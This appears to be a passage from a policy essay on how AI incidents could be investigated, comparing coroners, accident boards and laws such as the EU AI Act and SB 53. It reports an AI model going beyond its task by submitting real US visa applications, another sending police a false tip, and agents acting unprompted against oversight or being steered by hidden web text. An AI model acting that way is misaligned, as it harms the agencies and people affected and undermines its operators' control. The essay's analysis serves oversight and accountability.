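Suppose two AI developers each have ten serious incidents. One keeps full records, and investigators trace eight of its incidents to faults in its model. The other keeps almost no records, and all ten of its incidents are ruled undetermined. If only proven failures are counted, the second developer has none, so its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to start keeping better records.

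A developer with good records could use the Maryland office's reasoning instead. Most AI incidents have several contributors, and investigators will rarely be able to say how much each one mattered. In the prescription case, the developer could point to the pharmacist who approved the dose in four seconds. If investigators accepted that as a reason for an undetermined finding, they would reach one in almost every case. The coroner's test avoids this problem because several things can each make a more than minimal contribution.

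How much a company gains from an undetermined finding depends on what others can do with a finding. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil actions for damages, according to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), so an airline has less to gain in court from an undetermined finding. An AI company under a similar rule would still care about its reputation and its regulators.

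Governments can benefit from uncertainty too. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN mission's figure of 157 deaths and cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, an AI targeting system, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

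The Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

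Calling Maven's part in the strike undetermined would be wrong, because the investigators may well have determined it. Meanwhile, other people offer their own explanations. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells Bloomberg's account. Its headline mentions only AI, but its text also lists old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts.

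### Four reasons for not knowing

Several of the Maryland reviewers wanted examiners to explain why they had written "undetermined". For AI incidents, an investigator could choose from four reasons. The list is a new proposal, and nobody has tried it on real cases:

- **Never recorded.** Nobody made a record that could have answered the question.
- **Lost or altered.** Somebody made the record, but it no longer exists or is no longer reliable.
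- **Withheld.** The record exists, and whoever has it will not let the investigator use it.
- **Complete but inconclusive.** The investigator had all the relevant evidence known to exist, and it did not settle the question.

Some cases are easy to classify. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history counts as "withheld", because British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand it over. The message board that OpenAI erased before the attack on Hugging Face counts as "lost". Anthropic's search for the origin of Claude's behaviour in training comes close to "complete but inconclusive".

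"Withheld" seems the right label for the model that OpenAI encrypted after the attack on Hugging Face, but it sounds like an accusation, and OpenAI may have encrypted the model for security reasons. The investigator should record the company's explanation next to the label.

The hardest case, and probably the most common, is when a company replies, "We have no log of that request." The company may never have made one, may have deleted it on schedule, or may be lying. Unlike a regulator with only a few screenshots, an investigator with access to the company's systems could look for gaps in the numbering of the logs, check the retention settings for that date and ask whether backups exist.

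So the form also needs an entry for "missing, reason not established". Without it, investigators would have to guess why the evidence was missing, just as they would have to guess the cause without an "undetermined" category. The investigator could also require the company to explain the gap in a signed statement, as a coroner already can. A false statement should carry a serious penalty.

Investigators can sometimes measure whether a record is complete, as the METR and Redwood team did at OpenAI by trying to trace randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. An investigator who wants to write "complete but inconclusive" should have to report a similar check. Even then, "complete" can only mean complete for now, because later incidents can provide new evidence. The investigators of flight 585 in 1992, for example, did not have the evidence from later crashes.

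This list would not have solved Maryland's problem. In the reviewers' opinion, the medical examiner's office had enough evidence in the 29 disputed cases but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so it could have chosen "complete but inconclusive" in all of them. The remedy is to make investigators explain their reasoning and to have outsiders review a sample of cases without knowing the original findings. Maryland took more than three years to design and carry out its audit. Reviewing AI incidents might be quicker because transcripts are easy to copy, although removing private information would still take work.

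### Holding missing records against a company

English civil courts have another way to handle missing records, called an adverse inference. If a party fails to produce evidence that it should have, the court can assume that the evidence would have hurt that party's case.

*Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) applied this idea to records that never existed. The claim concerned noise on the company's boats, which the company should have measured but had not. The claimant lost at first because there were no readings to prove his case. The Court of Appeal then decided in his favour, which New Law Journal describes as an extension of the rule on destroyed documents. According to Civil Litigation Brief's *proving things 260 court of appeal judgment on adverse inferences* (2025), the court held that the company could not claim the noise was acceptable when its own breach of duty was the reason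 there were no measurements. In such a case, a judge should treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

But a missing record does not guarantee that the claimant will win, because judges still have to weigh any other evidence. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd*, a former factory worker argued that his employer had a duty to survey the noise for 44 years and had produced no surveys. Parklane Plowden notes that the employer had not explained their absence either. However, an engineer instructed by both sides had used comparable evidence and could not conclude that the noise exceeded the relevant limit. The trial judge rejected the claim, and the Court of Appeal eventually upheld that decision. CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal clarifies approach to findings of fact* (2019) presents the case as a clarification of Keefe.

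How much a missing record should change an investigator's mind depends on why records go missing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer knew its model made dosing errors, and the developer cannot find the relevant test results. If it loses 1 in 20 harmless results but half of the damaging ones, the results are ten times more likely to be missing if it knew, so the investigator should raise the 30% to about 81%. If the developer deletes every result after 30 days, whatever it contains, the results are equally likely to be missing whether or not it knew, and the estimate should stay at 30%.

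Apart from probability, courts also draw these inferences because nobody should benefit from breaking a duty to keep records. This makes sense when a court is deciding who should pay, but less sense for an investigator trying to find out what happened, who might blame the company with the worst records while the real fault goes unrepaired.

The rule also requires that someone had a duty to keep the missing records. A medical practice may legally choose to have its AI supplier store nothing. It would then be unfair to hold the missing log against the supplier, and perhaps against the practice too if nobody had told it to keep one. For adverse inferences to be of much use in AI incidents, the law would have to specify who must keep which records and for how long.

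An inquest is poorly suited to drawing adverse inferences, because it has no claimant or defendant and the coroner cannot appear to decide civil liability. But the Chief Coroner advises that findings of fact are allowed "however robustly stated", although words such as "negligence" and "carelessness" are best avoided. A coroner could therefore write that the developer had kept no record of the request, and leave a civil court to decide what to infer from that.

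### Acting before anyone knows the cause

An investigator can recommend precautions without having established the cause, as coroners do in prevention of future deaths reports. The two explanations for the crash of flight 585 were a faulty rudder, which would justify testing the same part in other 737s, and a mountain rotor, which would justify better warnings about the wind. Investigators could recommend both precautions without choosing between the explanations. A 40% chance that a part brought down an airliner is enough reason to test that part in the rest of the fleet.

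In the prescription case, the software could block any dose that is double the patient's last one until a pharmacist compares it with the hospital letter. This check would help whether the model made a one-in-a-thousand slip or had learned something wrong in training.

Companies may object to paying to fix faults that nobody has shown their systems have. This is fair when the precaution is expensive, such as withdrawing a model that thousands of clinics use, but much less convincing when it is an extra check on a few prescriptions a day. Too many checks can also be dangerous, because pharmacists who see dozens of warnings may stop reading them.

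Precautions chosen without knowing the cause can also fail to prevent harm. A block on doubled doses would do nothing for a patient whose dose the agent cut in half. The practice might go years without another overdose, and its staff might think they had solved the problem. The developer should therefore preserve the model, and someone should keep looking for the cause.

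## Who could investigate AI incidents with legal powers?

A developer may have good reasons to delete a model or stop looking for the cause of an incident, so somebody else needs the authority to prevent this. After a fatal accident in Britain, a coroner can have similar powers, and so can an accident investigation board, a permanent body of technical specialists whose only aim is to make future accidents less likely.

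### Coroners and accident boards

A coroner holds hearings in public, answers questions set by law and lets the dead person's family question witnesses. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) gathers evidence in private and publishes a report on the causes, with safety recommendations. It may not assign blame or liability, and bereaved families take no active part in its investigations.

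The board also keeps much of its evidence secret. The rules come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The High Court's *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022) explains them in detail. They cover witness statements, medical information, cockpit recordings, and the investigators' own opinions and drafts. Nobody may release these for purposes other than the investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely damage to that investigation and future ones. In England only the High Court can decide that, and an inspector who knowingly releases such a record without its permission commits a crime.

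The main reason for the secrecy is that pilots and engineers may stop talking openly to investigators if a court could later hear what they said. An AI engineer who had ignored a failed safety test would have the same worry.

Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings no matter who holds them, but it protects the other records only while the board holds them. Requests for those records go to the original source where possible. A similar rule for AI would let a coroner demand logs from the company, but not the board's interviews with the company's engineers.

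It is less clear that an agent's transcript should have the strong protection of a cockpit recording. That protection is partly meant to preserve the crew's privacy and dignity. Users' conversations raise similar concerns, but an agent's notes to itself usually don't. The High Court also mentions the risk of discouraging people from fitting cameras. AI companies might likewise keep fewer logs if they expected the logs to be used in court, but a law could require them to keep the logs.

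### The Norfolk helicopter

In March 2014 four men died in a helicopter crash in Norfolk. The AAIB published its report in October 2015, and the inquests followed in January 2016. According to UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations*, before the inquests the coroner sent the AAIB and its Chief Inspector several notices demanding the cockpit voice and flight data recorder, or a transcript. They did not comply, and she fined the Chief Inspector £100 twice.

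The High Court decided that the coroner had no power to make those demands, because Schedule 5's general power to demand documents did not override the specific law on air accidents. According to Temple Garden Chambers' *Divisional Court gives definitive ruling on Air Accident Investigation Branch disclosure regime* (2016), the marine and rail boards have similar rules.

Lord Thomas, then the Lord Chief Justice, also said that a coroner should not reinvestigate the cause after a board has done so, unless there is credible evidence that the board's investigation was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". Coroners can wait for the board's report, use its findings as the evidence on the cause and, if necessary, ask an inspector for a short explanation. Lord Thomas complained that overlapping investigations waste a great deal of money.

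This division of work would suit many deaths involving AI. In the prescription case, a board's specialists could spend months investigating why the agent wrote 6 mg. The coroner could then accept their explanation, or accept that they hadn't found one, and focus on how the patient died.

But a coroner should defer only to a body that is independent as well as expert. According to UK Inquest Law Blog, a hospital's report on its own failings is unlikely to qualify, even if the hospital brings in an outsider to lead it. By the same reasoning, a coroner shouldn't defer to an AI developer's report on its own model. The METR and Redwood report on OpenAI's agents might not qualify either, because OpenAI chose the dates and could redact the text.

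### A coroner who could not check

A later case shows the drawback of deferring to a board. On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during the Shoreham air show and killed eleven men. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived but did not remember the accident. After an 18-month investigation, the AAIB found that the jet was too low at the top of a loop to complete it safely, and that Hill had not flown an escape manoeuvre. But it could not draw firm conclusions about what had influenced his performance that day.

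Prosecutors charged Hill with manslaughter. His defence raised the possibility that some cognitive impairment had affected his flying, and the jury acquitted him in 2019. The AAIB then reviewed that theory, found "no new and significant evidence" for it and declined to reopen its investigation.

Hill later gave the coroner a paper by a friend, a children's cancer doctor, suggesting a specific way that lack of oxygen to the brain might have impaired him. She asked the High Court for the cockpit footage and related evidence from the trial to decide whether the paper cast credible doubt on the AAIB's work. The jury had already watched the footage in open court, but according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*, she could not use it.

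The coroner wanted the footage to find out whether there was a flaw, but she could not see it without credible evidence of one. The refusal may have been right in this case, since the doctor claimed no expertise in aviation medicine or neurology. It also did not prevent her from disagreeing with the criminal jury. In December 2022, she recorded that all eleven men had been unlawfully killed, a conclusion that requires proof only on the balance of probabilities.

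Making outsiders prove a flaw before they can check the evidence would be a bad rule for AI. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the Claude incidents within about six weeks, and a public board could make a similar mistake. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing it if they couldn't see the transcripts. An AI board could instead give qualified outsiders a copy of the evidence to check.

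### Starting an inquiry when nobody has died

Coroners also investigate matters other than deaths. In England and Wales, anyone who finds an object that may be treasure must report it to the coroner within 14 days, and the coroner can hold an inquest to decide whether it is. In Victoria, Australia, coroners investigate fires. The Coroners Court of Victoria's *Submission by the Coroners Court to the Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence* describes fire and death investigations in the same terms: the coroner finds out when, where, how and why the fire happened, looks for ways to prevent another and does not assign blame.

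Coroners' inquiries into fires are a better precedent for AI incidents than their inquiries into deaths, because the coroner looks for the cause of a fire even if nobody died. But defining which AI incidents deserve an inquiry is much harder than recognising a fire.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices for AI developers. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits or human oversight that its operator set. An incident can meet this definition without harming anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident.

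Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. No coroner could investigate this case, but an investigator might learn a lot from it because it resembles the attacks on real companies that Anthropic had already disclosed.

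However, the American definition would be a poor trigger for an inquiry. It excludes actions that an attacker instructed, for example through hidden text on a web page, and an investigator may need weeks to find out whether there was an attacker. A company could avoid an inquiry by immediately blaming an attacker, even if the inquiry would have found that there wasn't one. A coroner needs only "reason to suspect" that a death is of a kind that must be investigated, and can stop if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken.

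An inquiry also can't start until somebody notices the incident. Hoefer reports that another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and that Anthropic did not detect it until late September. If the company had kept its logs for only 30 days, those covering the tip would have been deleted before anyone knew to investigate.

No board could investigate every near miss. A reasonable rule might require a board to investigate deaths and other severe harm, and let it choose among other incidents.

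### What the law already allows

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a public body access to a model. It has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that triages emergency patients, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months. A provider has to report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the deadline is ten days. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This protection is weak because the provider does not have to wait for their permission. National authorities can demand documents and training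 data and, as a last resort, source code.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that would leave investigators without most of them until as late as December 2027.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its AI Office can demand information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's normal interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Act does not mention weights here, but the wording may be broad enough to cover experiments on a model's internals. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

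These powers are much stronger than a coroner's, but the Commission has them to check compliance and investigate large-scale risks. Nobody has to use them to explain a particular incident. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. But EU rules did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers.

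California's SB 53 is mainly a reporting law. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 itself gives the office no power to demand logs or test a model. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (GovAI). The wrong dose in the prescription case probably wouldn't either, since the law focuses on catastrophic risk and loss of control.

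*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind California's SB 53, which is that companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California still needs to make sure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents.

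Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving one kind of AI, self-driving vehicles. Like the AAIB, they work to reduce future risks and do not establish blame. They can demand information, enter premises and examine or seize evidence, probably including the driving software. They can investigate incidents in which nobody died. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have little to investigate yet.

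In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has used an older power to demand documents about safety incidents and safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The FTC can require documents, physical things, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. A determined FTC might therefore obtain evidence from inside a model, but it would be investigating whether the company had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them.

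| Law | Who can compel evidence | What they can get | Does it reach model internals? | If the cause stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documents, logs, training data, sometimes source code | Training data, yes; weights, unclear | No standard finding |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Information, and access to evaluate the model | Probably | No standard finding |
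| SB 53 | Attorney general, who can sue over missing reports | Incident reports | No | No standard finding |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Inspectors | Information, vehicles and other evidence | Probably, for driving software | No standard finding, but a safety report can explain the doubt |
| Consumer protection law in the US | FTC | Documents, things, answers and testimony | Possibly | The FTC can close the case without explaining the incident |
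| Coroners and Justice Act 2009 | Coroner | Documents, things and statements | Possibly, but untested | Open or narrative conclusion |

Only coroners have a standard way to tell the public that the cause remains unknown. It would be easy to add one to the other laws, but much harder to give coroners the Commission's technical staff and power to impose large fines.

### Proposals for a new investigator

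Most early proposals focused on collecting reports. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (CSET, 2024), Dixon and Frase complained that the United States had no coordinated policy for recording AI incidents, let alone investigating them. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed that the government collect incident reports, coordinate the response to major incidents and then investigate their root causes.

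Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that reporting systems are rarely used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because each aim undermines the other. Staff are unlikely to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary. The American aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

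An inquest is supposed to help prevent deaths, but it takes place in public, and the coroner can record a conclusion of unlawful killing. An accident board separates learning from blame more clearly and leaves punishment to others. This difference counts somewhat against the coroner as a model for investigating AI incidents.

The Aspen Policy Academy's framework for Utah relies on an incentive instead of compulsion. Utah exempts some companies from certain rules while they test AI products under supervision. StateScoop reports that the framework would have these companies sign a pledge to publish the findings of incident investigations, which officials, developers and industry experts would carry out together. The exemption gives companies a reason to sign, but the pledge would not bind developers outside the scheme. The company whose product had failed would also take part in the investigation.

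The incidents of summer 2026 led to stronger proposals. In September GovAI recommended compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training or testing. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and governments to check that companies make the fixes they promise. Together, these measures would fill many of the gaps in the OpenAI investigation.

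In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal in Congress. An earlier US body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, shows what such a board might achieve. Starting in 2022, this panel of officials and private experts reviewed major hacks without any power to compel evidence. In 2024 it reported on hackers who had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the emails of senior US officials. The board stated plainly that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had got the key. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving a probable explanation on its website for months after the company had stopped believing that the evidence supported it.

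The board still faulted Microsoft, concluding that better security would have prevented the attack, and recommended changes. This is probably the best American example of an undetermined finding about a technology company. But Microsoft had cooperated, and another company might not. The board's members also had little job security, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025 while they were investigating another hack.

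Congressional committees can investigate AI companies and compel evidence. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their promises to investigate the industry. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be. But committees choose their targets for political reasons, and an engineer at a televised hearing has good reason to say as little as possible.

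The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and mandatory incident reporting. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discusses how difficult it is to identify what caused a harm.

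A regulator should not be the only investigator, though, because it would be investigating itself if it had approved the model that caused the harm or ignored an earlier warning. The United States separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s for much the same reason.

### Borders, secrets and money

The biggest practical difficulty for most countries is that the evidence is abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Aviation handles this through the Chicago Convention. If an American-built airliner crashes in Britain, Britain investigates and the United States can send a representative, with advisers from the manufacturer. AI has no such treaty, and the United States has no AI board that could send a representative.

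For now, a country's main leverage is access to its market. The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe before they offer a model there. Britain could do the same, but a developer might prefer to leave a smaller market than to hand over its training records. A British investigator could download a Chinese model with published weights and test it without asking anyone, but still couldn't get the training data.

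Companies will also object that investigators would expose their trade secrets, but air accident investigators already see aircraft manufacturers' trade secrets. The NTSB can publish them only in limited circumstances, such as to protect public safety after the company has had a chance to comment. An AI board could work under a similar rule. Coroners would find it harder to protect trade secrets, because the rules for inquests allow them to exclude the public from a hearing only for national security. A coroner could ask a board to examine the secret material and explain its findings without revealing it.

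The weights need more protection than most secrets, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. Investigators could have the developer seal a copy on the developer's computers and compute its hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. They could run their tests there and check the hash each time. The hash can't prove that the developer sealed the right model, so investigators would also need records showing which version was running during the incident.

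Few people have the skills for this work, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. That is a good argument for a single national board, since an ordinary coroner might see one such case in ten years. A board can also borrow specialists. In the Shoreham investigation, the AAIB had the Royal Air Force's aviation medicine centre analyse the pilot's decisions. An AI board in Britain could use staff from the AI Security Institute, as long as they hadn't tested the model under investigation before its release.

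The NTSB lets manufacturers take part in its investigations, although they can't send lawyers. Boeing's engineers know things about a 737 that nobody else does. They also have an interest in the outcome, so the board has to keep control of the tests and write the conclusions itself. A board for AI incidents would probably need developers' engineers too, under the same conditions.

Prosecutors may want the same evidence as the board. After the Shoreham crash, the police asked the High Court for various material from the AAIB's investigation, but the court released only the footage from the pilot's own camera. The police had to build the rest of the case themselves. The inquest waited for the trial and ended more than seven years after the crash. An AI investigation could not safely wait that long to collect its evidence, so the board would need to preserve the model and logs at once, whatever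 the police decided.

Hoefer warns that a candid incident report could be as useful for suing or prosecuting a company as for preventing the next incident. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. This could help, but only if the protection were narrow. It might cover what engineers told the investigators, as it does in aviation, but a company should not be able to keep its existing logs from a court by giving them to the board.

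The last objection is cost. The METR and Redwood team used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days at OpenAI, and a fuller investigation would have cost more. Governments could recover the money through a levy on developers, and one good investigation could serve every country where people use the model. Even so, a popular model might produce more incidents in a week than a board could investigate in a year. The board would have to choose the cases it expected to learn most from, and some of those would be near misses. If the board did not investigate a death, the family would still need a coroner.
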